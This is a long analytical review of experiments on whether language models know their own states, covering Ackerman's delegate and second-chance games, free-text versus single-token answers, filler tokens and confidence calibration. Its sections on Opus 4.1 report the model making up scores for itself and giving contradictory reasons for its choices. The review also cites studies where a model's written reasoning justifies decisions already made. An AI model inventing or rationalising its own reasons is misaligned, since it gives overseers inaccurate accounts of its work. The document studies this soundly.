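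Only the three OpenAI models passed on both sets. GPT-4.1 is the clearest case in *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, because it became more certain as it moved to its second choice. Ackerman suspects that something in OpenAI's post-training is responsible. OpenAI's models were also the most biased towards answering in the Delegate Game, so doing well at one game doesn't imply doing well at the other. Ackerman concludes that anticipating one's own answer is a separate skill from judging one's confidence in it, and a rarer one.

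Grok 3's lift on the multiple-choice sets came with raised entropy. It had no lift on the short-answer sets, although in the Delegate Game it could sometimes name the answer it would have given. Ackerman takes this as a sign that a model may have information about its own states without being able to use it strategically.

### Why the models changed so few answers

Even the best models achieved a lift of only about 0.5, half the ideal. A model with a neutral change rate of 20% would reach that lift by changing 60% of its answers in the game. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* had reported a best result of only a quarter of the ideal.

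Ackerman argues that people would change at least 75% of their answers and would be most successful on questions where they had a clear favourite. Someone who can anticipate their answer will avoid it, and someone who can't should repeat it by accident only a quarter of the time, because there are four options. Nobody has yet run the game on people to check this. All the models changed well under 75% of their answers, and every model was less likely to change an answer when its baseline entropy was lower, meaning that it had been more confident in that answer.

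*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* reports the opposite relationship, with uncertainty predicting less change. This may have been a slip, because Ackerman's argument would predict this pattern in people, yet the report cites it as a difference between models and people.

The final result is what one would expect if the feedback lowers the logit of the model's leading option by a limited amount. Suppose it lowers the logit by 2. The answer then changes if that option was 1 ahead of the next, but not if it was 4 ahead. A model like this has some information about which answer it favours, since the feedback lowers that answer's logit in particular, but it doesn't follow a rule such as "find my earlier answer and exclude it". Added noise would produce a similar relationship with entropy, because it also changes close decisions most easily.

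Models may also repeat an answer because they reject the feedback. When a model is confident and right, the question itself gives it strong evidence that the feedback is false. It might correctly predict its earlier answer and still choose it again. This counts as a failure at the game because the model was told to give a different answer, but the cause would be a failure to follow the instruction rather than a lack of self-knowledge. Comparing how often a model changes its answer on questions it had got right and wrong, at the same baseline confidence, would help to separate the two explanations.

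### Is it the model's own answer that it avoids?

A model could pass all of Ackerman's tests by ranking the options by plausibility and choosing the second. It would avoid its earlier answer whenever that answer ranked first. But the model wouldn't need to represent the top option as its own answer, and Singh and colleagues would probably say that it didn't represent its own states as states.

Another model might also do well with the same strategy. If most capable models find the same wrong option tempting, another model could avoid GPT-4o's earlier answer by avoiding that option. The three strategies Ackerman tested don't include this one. To test for privileged access, one could give other models of similar ability the same questions, ask them to choose something GPT-4o had not chosen, and see whether GPT-4o still did better. Ackerman's results are better evidence that some models can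 suppress their preferred answer within one forward pass than that they know the answer in a way no outsider could. On his conference poster, he concedes that he can't fully rule out that models use facts about themselves learned in post-training.

In the comments on his essay *Introspection in LLMs*, Ackerman speculates about how a network could do this in a single pass. Post-training in which models evaluate their own outputs might lead them to settle on an answer in earlier layers, so that later layers can take the context into account. In this game, the later layers would combine the answer with the instruction to avoid it. He has not examined any model's activations to test the idea.

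### Related results from newer models

Ackerman's results for this game stop at models from August 2025, but a related test covers some newer models. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models to predict whether a change to a prompt would change their answer, then compared the predictions with what the models did. Like Ackerman, they correct for the base rate. A model whose answers change only 5% of the time could be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change, so they measure improvement over a simple rule of that kind.

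In one example, adding a misleading fact to a school-level maths problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623, which is correct, to 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models predicted that their answer would stay the same. The 18 models tested showed limited skill, and on this task some smaller models did better than several stronger ones.

Claude Opus 4.7 made such a mistake even when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. It had to predict whether its code would start using explicit loops if the prompt asked for helper variables named `for_`, `while_` and `range_`. It concluded that it would probably just assign dummy variables, but all five samples of its code used a loop, compared with two of five under the original prompt. Reinforcement learning improved the scores of three families of open-weight models, but Zeng and colleagues do not regard the gains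 as clear evidence of privileged access.

### What the wording and format checks show

Ackerman also ran a milder version of the Second Chance Game prompt. He removed the first line of the system prompt and changed the user's message to "Your answer was incorrect. Choose again". *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* reports that the models changed fewer answers overall, by 3.0 percentage points on GPQA (P = 0.02) and 4.4 on SimpleMC (P = 0.01). The pattern across models was much the same. A model's score therefore depends partly on how firmly the prompt asks for a change, but the differences between models don't seem to come from one particular wording.

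The milder prompt is also closer to the neutral one, since both include an instruction to choose again. They differ mainly in whether the model is told its earlier answer was wrong or lost, so comparing them is a cleaner test of how models respond to being told they were wrong. But the user's message still asked for a single letter, so this check doesn't show what would happen if the model could write more.

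The other check compared answer formats, and Ackerman found no significant difference between the multiple-choice and short-answer sets (P = 0.26). This is weak evidence that format doesn't matter, because the data may be compatible with a moderate difference as well as with none. An average across models can also hide individual cases such as Grok 3, which had a lift only on the multiple-choice sets.

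The scores in the two formats don't mean quite the same thing, either. A random choice among four letters repeats the earlier answer a quarter of the time, whereas a random short answer would hardly ever repeat it. Ackerman could use the second-choice and entropy tests only on multiple-choice questions, so a lift on the short-answer sets could more easily come from a strategy other than self-modelling. In both formats, the model gives only an answer, so comparing letters with names or dates doesn't show what happens when a model can explain its choice or reason before making it.

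Ackerman ran the Gemini 2.5 models with and without thinking mode, which comes closest to testing whether reasoning helps. In thinking mode, both Flash and Flash Lite had a significant lift on both multiple-choice sets. Without it, Flash still had a significant lift on both, but Flash Lite had one only on GPQA. The game should be fairly easy for a model that can reason first, since it can work out its likely answer and then choose another. Yet no model in either mode got much beyond half the ideal change rate, so a shortage of computation is probably not the only thing that limits performance.

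## What models write when they are not held to a single letter

In late 2025, a reader of Ackerman's essay on introspection objected to the idea that introspection in a language model must happen within one forward pass. The reader argued that a network can do only so much in one pass, so this requirement might exclude real introspection merely because longer output is hard to interpret. Ackerman partly agreed, and replied that he had just run Claude Opus 4.1 on a version of the Delegate Game without the strong instruction to output a single token, with the scoring adapted to handle longer replies. Opus often wrote introspective-sounding text, but its performance did not change, "remaining very marginal at best".

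On this evidence, the single-letter instruction kept Opus from explaining its answers but did not lower its score. Ackerman's comment includes no examples or figures, but the appendix to Ackerman's paper contains explanations that Opus 4.1 and Grok 3 wrote when the prompt did not require an answer alone. These explanations suggest why the extra text helped so little.

### Opus 4.1 and its invented scores

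The five published explanations from Opus are for SimpleMC questions. In each, Opus begins with the record of 50 earlier questions.

| Own score, according to Opus | Teammate's score, according to Opus | Reason given | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 of 50 (22%) | 19 of 50 (38%) | Teammate did better; very specific question | Delegate |
| Not available | 18 of 50 (36%) | Teammate below 50%; very specific question | Answer |
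| 32 of 50 (64%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | Own score is higher | Answer |
| 32 of 50 (64%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | Own score is higher | Answer |
| 32 wrong of 50 (36%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | Scores are equal; no confident knowledge of the subject | Answer |

The teammate's real score was 40% (20 out of 50), so Opus's count was fairly accurate. Opus could count the teammate's score from the marks in the prompt, but the prompt has no marks for Opus's own answers. Opus acknowledged this once and otherwise made up a score for itself.

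Ackerman suggests that Opus adjusted either these scores or its upcoming decision to make the two agree. A simpler possibility is that the number 32 came from the teammate's results. By Opus's count the teammate got 18 questions right, which leaves 32 wrong, and Opus may have reported that 32 as its own result, twice as right answers and once as wrong ones. Five excerpts are too few to be sure.

Its other reasons are no more consistent. Opus once said it was delegating because the question was very specific, but it answered other questions that were just as specific. In another case, it said it was answering because the teammate's accuracy was below 50%, when it should have compared that accuracy with its own chance of getting the question right. In the last case in the table, it wrote that it had no confident knowledge of the subject, then answered. A blind guess among four options is right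 25% of the time, so if Opus really didn't know, delegating would have raised the team's chance of a correct answer by 15 percentage points.

Even a correct overall score would not have helped Opus much. If it chose based only on scores of 50% for itself and 40% for its teammate, it would answer every question, because an average doesn't show which questions to hand over. A made-up average that changes from one question to the next is worse, because the choices then vary for reasons unrelated to the questions. When the explanations mention the question, they mostly call it very specific, which is true of nearly every question in this set.

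All this looks like confabulation. Ackerman takes the contradictions as a sign that no real internal signal was guiding Opus, though he also considers that it may have had a poor signal or followed some obscure strategy. The text alone isn't enough to tell, because a model could make good choices from an internal signal and still invent its reasons, as people sometimes do. Opus's choices were also barely related to its baseline results, which is stronger evidence against a useful signal.

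### Did the invented score cause the decision?

Opus wrote its reasons before its choice, so the invented score was already part of its input when it wrote its choice. The score could have influenced the decision, or Opus could have decided earlier and written a score to match. Research on other models has found both patterns.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied reasoning models that could call a tool. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, and it could predict whether the model would call the tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations towards the opposite decision changed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision. If Opus works like this, it gave the 64% figure to justify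 a choice it had already made.

*Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model whose decision about whether to intervene took shape as it reasoned in writing. A probe on its activations before the reasoning predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.66, barely better than the 0.63 that a classifier achieved from the text alone. After the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.98. When a model had to decide without reasoning, a probe at the same point in the prompt as the 0.66 probe already reached 0.997. The format therefore seems to have determined when the decision formed.

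Text can also steer a decision whether or not it is true. Saxena and Upadhyay showed this by inserting sentences of confidence or doubt into models' reasoning. Their method would work well on Opus's explanations. A researcher could change "64%" to "22%" in the middle of an explanation and let the model continue. If Opus then delegated, the score affected its decision, and if it answered anyway, the score probably had no effect.

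A model's reasons may also depend very little on what it decides. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the written reasoning of eight models when information in the prompt conflicted with what they knew. Two pieces of reasoning that led to different decisions were about 96% as similar to each other as two that led to the same decision. Only GPT-4o showed a statistically reliable link between its reasoning and its decision. Self-rated confidence was slightly more informative. Even for obscure facts, it weakly predicted the decision and had a correlation of 0.13 with whether the model knew the fact.

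### Grok 3 and its unused answers

Grok 3, which delegated too much, used the opposite order. It output T first and explained afterwards, so the explanation could not have influenced the choice. In effect, it made the same one-token decision as under the single-letter instruction.

Grok gave poor reasons for delegating. In two of the published SimpleQA examples, it wrote that its teammate had got only 5 of 50 questions right and that it had little confidence in the teammate, then delegated as a "test" of what the teammate might know. The game does not reward such a test. But Grok also wrote the answer it would have given, which was informative.

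Ackerman compared these answers with Grok's baseline answers, and also looked at the average token probability of each baseline answer. Grok named the same date when that average was 0.74 and the same sports club when it was 0.62, but a different person when it was 0.29. Ackerman reports that SimpleQA answers in general often matched, and more consistently when the baseline probability was higher. On the GPSA questions, which require longer answers, the wording differed but the idea was often similar. For example, one question asked where to place primers, the short DNA sequences that mark out a stretch of a gene for copying. Grok put them in the second and third coding segments of the gene at baseline, and suggested the junction between those segments in the game.

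Grok and Opus both produced sentences about "I", but their results differed because they had to do different things to get those sentences right. To say what it would answer, Grok only had to answer the question, which the network does anyway. After the words "If I were to answer, I would say", it could continue much as it had at baseline. To state its own score correctly, Opus would have needed marks it had never seen, or it would have had to grade its 50 answers again.

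This also limits what Grok's answers can show about introspection. A model that just answered the question again would produce the same text, though Ackerman calls the answers a sort of spontaneous self-modelling. Such a model would also match its baseline answer more often when that answer had a high probability, because high-probability answers are more stable. Grok could have done this without any representation of its earlier answer or of itself.

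Grok did not use the information either. Its teammate was right 10% of the time, so it should have answered every question it had more than a 10% chance of getting right. That probably includes at least the two where it repeated its baseline answer, but it had already output T before it wrote the answer down. Opus wrote its text early enough to guide the decision, but the text contained little useful information.

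### Information in the text that the answer leaves out

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) measured how much information a model's text can contain beyond its final answer. They asked 20 models whether they could solve a problem, yes or no. For each of six benchmarks, they also picked a representative model, asked it 20 times about each problem, and used the share of "yes" answers as its confidence. They then trained a deliberately crude classifier to predict whether the model would get the problem right. The classifier used features of the question and of the model's reasoning about its confidence, such as length, hedges like "maybe" and self-corrections like "wait".

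On legal questions, Gemini Flash's own yes/no judgements had an AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance, while the classifier reached 0.79. For GPT-4o the figures were 0.63 and 0.70 on a mathematics benchmark, and 0.63 and 0.71 on a general knowledge benchmark. The classifier had the advantage of being trained on problems with known outcomes. Some of its success came from surface cues, since features of the question alone gave an AUC of 0.66 on the legal set. Even so, adding the reasoning text improved the prediction on all three benchmarks, so the text contained information that the final "yes" or "no" did not reflect.

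The classifier's success should not count as introspection by the model, because the classifier, not the model, found the useful pattern. Scoring free text instead of the final choice could therefore make a model look more introspective without changing what it can do with the information. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) found a similar gap between reporting and use. In most of the models tested, higher self-reported confidence went with higher accuracy, but the models did not consistently adjust the length of their reasoning to match their confidence.

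### Other answer formats in the Delegate Game

Ackerman also tried a narrower format, the decision-only game, to prevent competition between T and the answer letters. The model receives the question and outputs one token, which indicates whether it will answer or delegate. If it chooses to answer, it receives the question again and then gives a letter.

Ackerman ran this version on some of the models that had done well in the main game. Their decisions generally still correlated with their baseline entropy after he controlled for surface cues, but less strongly. Competition between tokens may account for the drop. Ackerman also thinks the awkward two-step prompt may have confused the models. Some drop was likely even if the format made no difference, because he chose models that had scored well the first time, and high scores are usually partly due to luck. A model may also work out its answer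 less fully when it doesn't have to give one yet, which would leave it with a weaker signal of its confidence.

He also compared multiple choice with short answers. The correlation between decisions and baseline correctness did not differ significantly between the two formats, but the P value was 0.08, so a modest difference may well exist. Equal correlations would not mean equal self-knowledge, because the highest possible correlation depends on baseline accuracy, which averaged about 48% on multiple choice and 23% on short answers. A model that answered half the questions, and chose them as well as possible, could reach a correlation of about 0.96 on multiple choice but only 0.54 on short answers, where it would have to answer many questions it was going to get wrong.

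Thinking mode is the closest the paper comes to free text. Models seemed to do worse in this mode when Ackerman compared their decisions with entropy, but he attributes this to the measure. After reasoning, models are nearly certain of one answer, so their entropy varies too little to predict much. A model may well have been unsure before or during its reasoning, but the final token no longer reflects that.

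### How much one run can show

Ackerman's informal run covers one model, and he gives no score, interval or number of questions. Suppose he used 450 questions, about as many as one of his question sets can supply. If both scores were near zero and the errors in the two runs were independent, the correlations would have to differ by about 0.13 to reach statistical significance. No model scored above 0.3 on this measure, so the run could easily have missed an improvement from free text that was large enough to matter for Opus in this game.

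Opus is also poorly suited to this test. It does not return token probabilities, so Ackerman couldn't use the more sensitive entropy-based measure. Its score was also marginal to begin with, so it may not have had much of a confidence signal for written reasoning to use. Free text might help more with a model whose choices already follow its entropy fairly closely, such as Grok 3.

Removing the instruction also affects the competition between T and the answer letters. When Opus writes "I should delegate this" before it outputs T, that competition is mostly over before the final token. If the competition made single-letter decisions follow uncertainty, a model that writes first loses that benefit. Reasoning could then improve the decision while the loss of competition made it worse, leaving the score about the same. The decision-only game would be a better comparison for free text than the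 original game, because it removes the competition without adding any text.

The new prompt allowed Opus to write but did not instruct it to assess the question, and Opus mainly compared track records. Instructing Opus to consider its knowledge of the subject before choosing might have had a different effect.

### Experiments that change only the format

No published version of the Delegate Game appears to compare answer formats across several models. But a few experiments from 2026 compare short and long output on the same problems, and in some the format makes a large difference.

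The largest effect comes from *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026), which tested 28 models on a game about who knows what. The model and a teammate play against two opponents. The players watch objects go into containers in a room, and anyone who leaves the room no longer sees what happens there. At the end, the model learns which player must name the contents of a container. It can then ask another player for information, tell another player something, or pass. Asking or telling loses half a point, and passing loses nothing. A right answer earns the answering player's team a point.

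In the self-knowledge part, the model itself will have to answer. If it stayed in the room to the end, it knows the contents and should pass. If it left while others stayed, someone may have moved the object, so it should ask its teammate. A model that always passed or always asked would succeed half the time.

When the models could output only their action, none did notably better than chance on the self-knowledge part, and the 22 models tested in that format averaged 52%. The ten human participants did not have this difficulty. Newer models did no better than older ones, although the newer ones had reached human level at judging what their teammate knew. When the models could reason in writing first, several recent ones reached human level on self-knowledge too. In one example, someone puts an apple in a box and the model's character then leaves the room. GPT-5 chose to pass when it had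 to act at once. When it could reason first, it noted that the players still in the room could have moved the apple, and it asked its teammate.

Two control experiments help explain the failure. In the first, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew, such as "When you left the room, the box contained an apple", and still allowed only an action as the answer. Among the more capable models, the average score on self-knowledge rose from 53% to 92%, so they could choose well in the short format once the facts were laid out. In the second, he kept the story and asked for a one-word answer about who knew what. The models were right 95% of the time about their teammate but only 62% of the time about themselves. A one-word limit evidently doesn't prevent a model from tracking knowledge in general, but something about applying the rules to itself took more than one forward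 pass.

Models that referred to themselves as "I" in their reasoning also tended to do better than those that used "you", as the scenario does. Very heavy use of "I" didn't help, because it went with reasoning in which the model kept insisting that it knew the answer.

This is good evidence that a strict format can hide an ability that a looser one reveals. But the ability is not introspection in the sense of privileged access, because any careful reader could tell from the scenario whether the character called "you" had missed something. Written reasoning helps the model collect the relevant facts. In the Delegate Game, the most important fact is the model's own chance of answering correctly, which the prompt does not contain.

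*DeclineCraft* (2026) is closer to the Delegate Game because it tests whether models decline questions they can't answer from the knowledge available to them. It compares 13 models with thinking switched on and off. When the models had only their own knowledge, thinking lowered the average rate of correct abstention by 14 percentage points (P = 0.001), while accuracy rose by only about one point. Thinking seems to have made the models more likely to give answers they could not support. However, a model that denies a question's premise gets no credit for abstaining, so a change in how models phrase their refusals could explain part of the drop.

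When the models also received documents retrieved by a search, thinking made almost no difference on average (−0.9 points, P = 0.68) because two opposite effects nearly cancelled out. With thinking, the six Qwen3 models abstained correctly 11.6 points more often, and the other seven models 11.6 points less often. A researcher who tested just one of these models could have concluded that reasoning helps or that it hurts, depending on the model. Ackerman's run with Opus has the same weakness, since it tested only one model.

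In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) varied the amount of reasoning and the instructions separately. A model predicted an outcome, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then either acted on the prediction or escalated the decision to a person. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule in similar cases. Some versions also specified that acting on a wrong answer would cost four times as much as escalating, which made it best to escalate whenever the accuracy was below 75%. The table shows how often each model made the right choice.

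| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| More reasoning and costs stated | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, allowing reasoning or stating the costs did little alone, but together they raised the score by almost 17 points. With reasoning alone, its predictions became more accurate but it escalated less often, so it acted on too many weak predictions. GPT-5-mini gained from each change separately and most from both. Because the prompt supplied the accuracy figure, these results measure how the models used information, not introspection. They suggest that a model may need to know what to weigh before room to write improves its choices. Opus's explanations show little sign that it knew what to weigh.

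### A comparison that would settle it

A proper test would give several models the same questions, teammate and record, and change only what they may output. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) has a suitable series of conditions for a related abstention task. In one condition, the model must answer every question, and in another it is merely told that it may abstain. In the rest, the model first reflects on and rates its confidence, its ability or the effort it expects to need. These last conditions are otherwise identical, so any difference between them must come from the kind of reflection.

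The conditions for the Delegate Game should include the single letter, the decision-only token, unguided free text, and a required assessment of the question before the choice. A condition in which the model chooses first and explains afterwards would show whether the text has to come before the decision to help. The researchers should score the same final choice in every condition and report how many replies they could not read. They should also check whether the team wins more points, since a higher correlation might not improve its score.

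Some of the models should have a measurable confidence signal. Kumaran and colleagues found that such a signal influences whether models abstain, but their models also had to answer with a single token and were not reasoning models. They say it is an open question whether confidence controls behaviour in the same way when models reason in writing.

The test would also have to be larger than Ackerman's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.1 in a low correlation, a researcher would need roughly 1,600 questions in each format for a single model, again assuming independent errors. About four models with 400 questions each would give similar precision for the average effect, though not for any one model. If free text raised the scores of models with a clear confidence signal but not the others, Opus's result would be specific to Opus. If it raised no model's scores, the single-letter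 instruction could not be the reason models do so poorly at this game.

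## Whether longer output adds introspection or only text to read back

Removing the single-letter instruction did not improve Opus 4.1's play in Ackerman's informal run. Other models might do better with longer output, but a better score wouldn't necessarily mean better introspection, because extra tokens add both computation and text that the model, like anyone else, can read.

### More computation and more text

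A network has a fixed number of layers, and during a forward pass information moves through them from first to last. While processing a token, each layer can use what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens. A result that emerges only in the last layer can influence later computation only through the choice of the next token. Once that token is in the input, the network can process it starting from the first layer.

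Even meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, add some computation. Each dot passes through all the layers, so the network can do more work in parallel, but the number of layers still limits how many steps it can do in sequence. Written reasoning also allows longer sequences, because each word carries a result back to the first layer.

Restricting a model to a one-letter answer leaves it no text of its own to read, but also limits how much it can compute. To judge whether it will get a question right, it may need to settle on an answer and then assess it in a single forward pass.

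### The dispute over a single forward pass

Ackerman limited introspection to a single forward pass for a practical reason. He argued that once a token goes back into the input, it is hard to tell whether the model knows its state directly or has inferred it from its own output. The reader who objected to this limit cited *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) for an example of thinking that spans many tokens without using their content.

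Pfau and colleagues trained a small four-layer network on a puzzle called 3SUM. The input is a list of digit strings, and the network must decide whether any three of them add up to a number ending in 0 in every column. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three qualify because both columns add up to 10. Networks that had to answer immediately did badly on long lists, even with five times as much training. The network reached 100% accuracy when a row of dots came before the answer.

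The network can divide the work among the dots. At each dot it adds one pair of strings, and in the next layer it looks for a third string that completes the pair. At the answer token, it checks whether it found a match at any dot. This works only for problems that split into parallel parts. Dots keep the network within TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, while a long enough written chain of thought can take it beyond that class. The network learned to use the dots only after training on worked solutions that already split the puzzle into parallel sums. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler tokens on ordinary benchmarks.

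Some larger models now benefit from filler text without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) inserted dots, numbers or letters between a question and the place for its answer. DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 31% to 61%. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", it rose from 54% to 72%. When the model had to look up two facts and add them, it gained only three points. Filler before the question didn't help. The closing instructions of a prompt also come between question and answer, so they might act as filler. If so, two prompts that both demand a single letter could allow different amounts of computation.

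To check that the model was using the filler, Brauer and colleagues copied the stored activations at the filler positions from one question's run into another's. With 100 dots on the Mozart type of question, the model then gave the answer that fitted the first question's fact 13% of the time. An outsider reading the text would have seen only dots, but an automated procedure with access to the activations recovered the intermediate values in 82–94% of cases. Under Song and colleagues' proposed definition, the model could still have privileged access, because the outsider must run both the network and the decoding procedure, which takes more computation.

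None of these tasks includes questions about the model's own states. Their results support the reader's point that a model can think across tokens without reading its own words, but they don't show that any model introspects this way. Dots would be a useful extra condition in the Delegate Game, because they add computation without adding anything to read. If dots raised the score, the single-letter format probably left the model too little computation. If only written reasoning raised it, the model needed either longer chains of steps or the text itself.

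### Predicting the answer from the reasoning

Ackerman conceded that he had built a technical difficulty into his definition without a principled reason. He offered two thought experiments that support opposite conclusions. In the first, people make tiny movements of the tongue or eye whenever they introspect, and cannot introspect if someone prevents the movements. We would still say that people introspect. In the second, you ask someone whether they know where a dish is. They blurt out that it is in the cupboard, hear themselves say so, and conclude that they must know. This doesn't seem like introspection, and the speaker has no advantage over anyone else who heard the answer.

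He leaned towards dropping the requirement and testing models both with and without written reasoning. He suggested giving the written reasoning to an observer model to see whether it can predict the final answer. If it can, the tested model is like the person who blurts out "cupboard". If it can't, the tested model is more like the network with the dots and may know something that an outsider doesn't.

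Written reasoning usually ends by stating its conclusion, so almost any observer could pass this test if it saw the whole text. The test would be more informative if it hid the ending or asked the observer for something the text doesn't state, such as whether the answer is right. Even then, a successful prediction wouldn't show that the model got its answer from the text, since Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict some decisions from a model's activations before it had written any reasoning.

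### The temperature experiments

In the temperature example, the model can infer its temperature only from the text. The software applies the temperature after the network has computed its logits, when it picks the next token. The setting therefore can't change the network's computation until it has affected a token that the network then reads as input. A model that had to name its temperature in a single token, with no earlier output to read, could only guess.

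Comșa and Shanahan got poor answers from Gemini Pro 1.0 when it had little text to go on. When they asked for its sampling temperature, it usually denied having one and sometimes confused the setting with body temperature. When they told it that it had one, it correctly guessed "low" at 0.5 but rambled without reaching an answer at 1.5. They then had it write a sentence about elephants before reflecting and choosing HIGH or LOW. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and chose LOW. At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents" and chose HIGH. Comșa and Shanahan selected these examples to illustrate a concept and did not measure how often the model was right. They count the elephant example as introspection, and would do so even if the reasoning took place in a hidden monologue.

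Kind (2025), in *Raising the Bar for LLM Introspection*, objects that someone else could write the start of the reply. Suppose a model is running at a high temperature, but its reply already contains a plain sentence about elephants and a paragraph concluding that the temperature is low. The model would then wrongly end with LOW. Kind proposes giving models with different internal states exactly the same text and letting each output one token. Any consistent difference in that token must then come from the models. This is a good argument for one-token answers, though Kind thinks temperature could probably never pass the test, because temperature acts only when the software picks a token.

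Song and colleagues ran the elephant test systematically on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from World of Warcraft). They ran each of the nine prompts three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, giving 567 replies per model. Every model nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one. Three of the four also answered HIGH more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

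A second experiment used the sentences written at temperatures up to 0.5 or from 1.5 upwards. All four models, now running at temperature 0, were given each sentence and a description of the prompt, and judged whether the sentence came from a high or a low setting. Models were no better at reporting their own temperature than other models were at guessing it, and accuracy was no better than chance in either case. *In-Context Neurofeedback* overstates this result when it summarises it as showing that an outside model can infer the temperature.

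Because no model could do the task, the comparison is weak evidence about privileged access. Two-thirds of the prompts also dictated the style, which made the task harder than necessary. A model that always chose HIGH for crazy sentences and LOW for factual ones would be right half the time on those prompts. If it got 80% right on the neutral ones, its overall accuracy would be only 60%. The self-reports were further handicapped because the model wrote its reflection at the temperature it was judging, so at high settings the reflection could be garbled.

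### Reasoning before stating confidence

Confidence is a better candidate for introspection than temperature, because a network could have an internal signal of it before writing anything. Reasoning might help the model put that signal into words, or it might just produce text from which any reader could tell that the answer is doubtful.

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tried to separate these explanations using the reasoning model DeepSeek R1-32B and 270 questions. They set the length of its reasoning by cutting it off or adding "Wait" to make it continue, then had it give an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. Without reasoning, its confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.56). With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, AUC rose to 0.80. On factual questions, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised AUC from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy barely changed,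 so better answers can't explain that gain.

They then showed GPT-4o-mini the reasoning alone and had it predict DeepSeek's answer. This closely resembles the test Ackerman proposed months later. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as DeepSeek's own confidence did (AUC 0.84 versus 0.85).

Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden confidence to report and relies on the alternatives that come up in its reasoning. The second claim is plausible, but the first goes too far. A model may have a signal it can't put into words, and Kumaran and colleagues found usable confidence signals in other models' probabilities and activations. Similar AUCs don't mean that two scores carry the same information. The correlation between GPT-4o-mini's scores and DeepSeek's was only 0.57, so each may have caught errors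 the other missed. A test of privileged access would check whether DeepSeek's confidence still helps predict its errors after controlling for GPT-4o-mini's score.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six question sets. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got fewer answers right than its counterpart (57% against 64%), but its confidence had the higher AUC (0.72 against 0.64). Qwen3 should provide the cleanest comparison because it is a single model with a thinking mode, but the published figures for that mode are identical to those for another model, QwQ, which suggests a copying error.

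The gains came mainly from exploring alternatives and backtracking. Prompting models to reason explicitly about their own confidence added little. This fits the idea that models judge their uncertainty from what they have written about the question rather than through introspection.

Multiple-choice formats can provide a similar clue. If a model works out an answer that isn't among the options, it has probably made a mistake. Yoon and colleagues found that non-reasoning models tended to choose the closest option in such cases and lower their confidence from 95% to 85%. This raised their AUC without requiring access to an internal state.

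Other studies found that reasoning can make models more overconfident. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, report that calibration kept getting worse as they allowed more reasoning. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that calibration was worst at moderate lengths. A little reasoning catches slips, but a moderate amount commits the model to one hypothesis. Much longer reasoning sometimes lets the model abandon a wrong hypothesis, though some overconfidence remains.

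Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. Lacombe and colleagues had models judge how confident experts are in claims about climate and health. The right answer depends on what the experts concluded, which a model can't recover by thinking for longer. Reasoning models got 48.7% right, while a system that could search for evidence got 89.3%.

The studies also measure different things. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, DeepSeek was right 63% of the time. Its confidence averaged about 95% on right answers and 80% on wrong ones. The overall average was 89%, which is 26 points above its accuracy. Its confidence was therefore useful for ranking answers but badly calibrated. In the Delegate Game, a better ranking would help a model pick which questions to hand over, but overconfidence would make it hand over too few.

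### Thinking mode in the Delegate Game

Ackerman's explanation for the weaker correlations in thinking mode was that answer entropy varies too little after reasoning, even at temperature 1. A standard formula gives an idea of how strong this effect can be. If $r$ is the original correlation and the spread of entropy shrinks to a fraction $u$ of its former size, the new correlation is

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

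If the relationship is linear and otherwise stays the same, shrinking the spread to a fifth of its original size lowers a correlation of 0.5 to about 0.11, even though the model uses its confidence just as before.

The final token can hide earlier uncertainty. Suppose a model reasons about the same question ten times and concludes A six times and C four times. Each time, it gives its chosen letter a probability of 99% and the other letter 1%. The entropy of the final token is then about 0.08 bits in every run, but the entropy of the answers across runs is about 0.97 bits. Measuring the final token after a single run gives the smaller figure, which makes the model look almost certain.

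Repeating the whole run several times would capture this variation but take several times as much compute. Podolak and Verma used a similar method as their benchmark. They sampled ten answers to each question without reasoning, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how widely the answers spread over the groups. This measure separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.88.

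### What format limits do to ordinary accuracy

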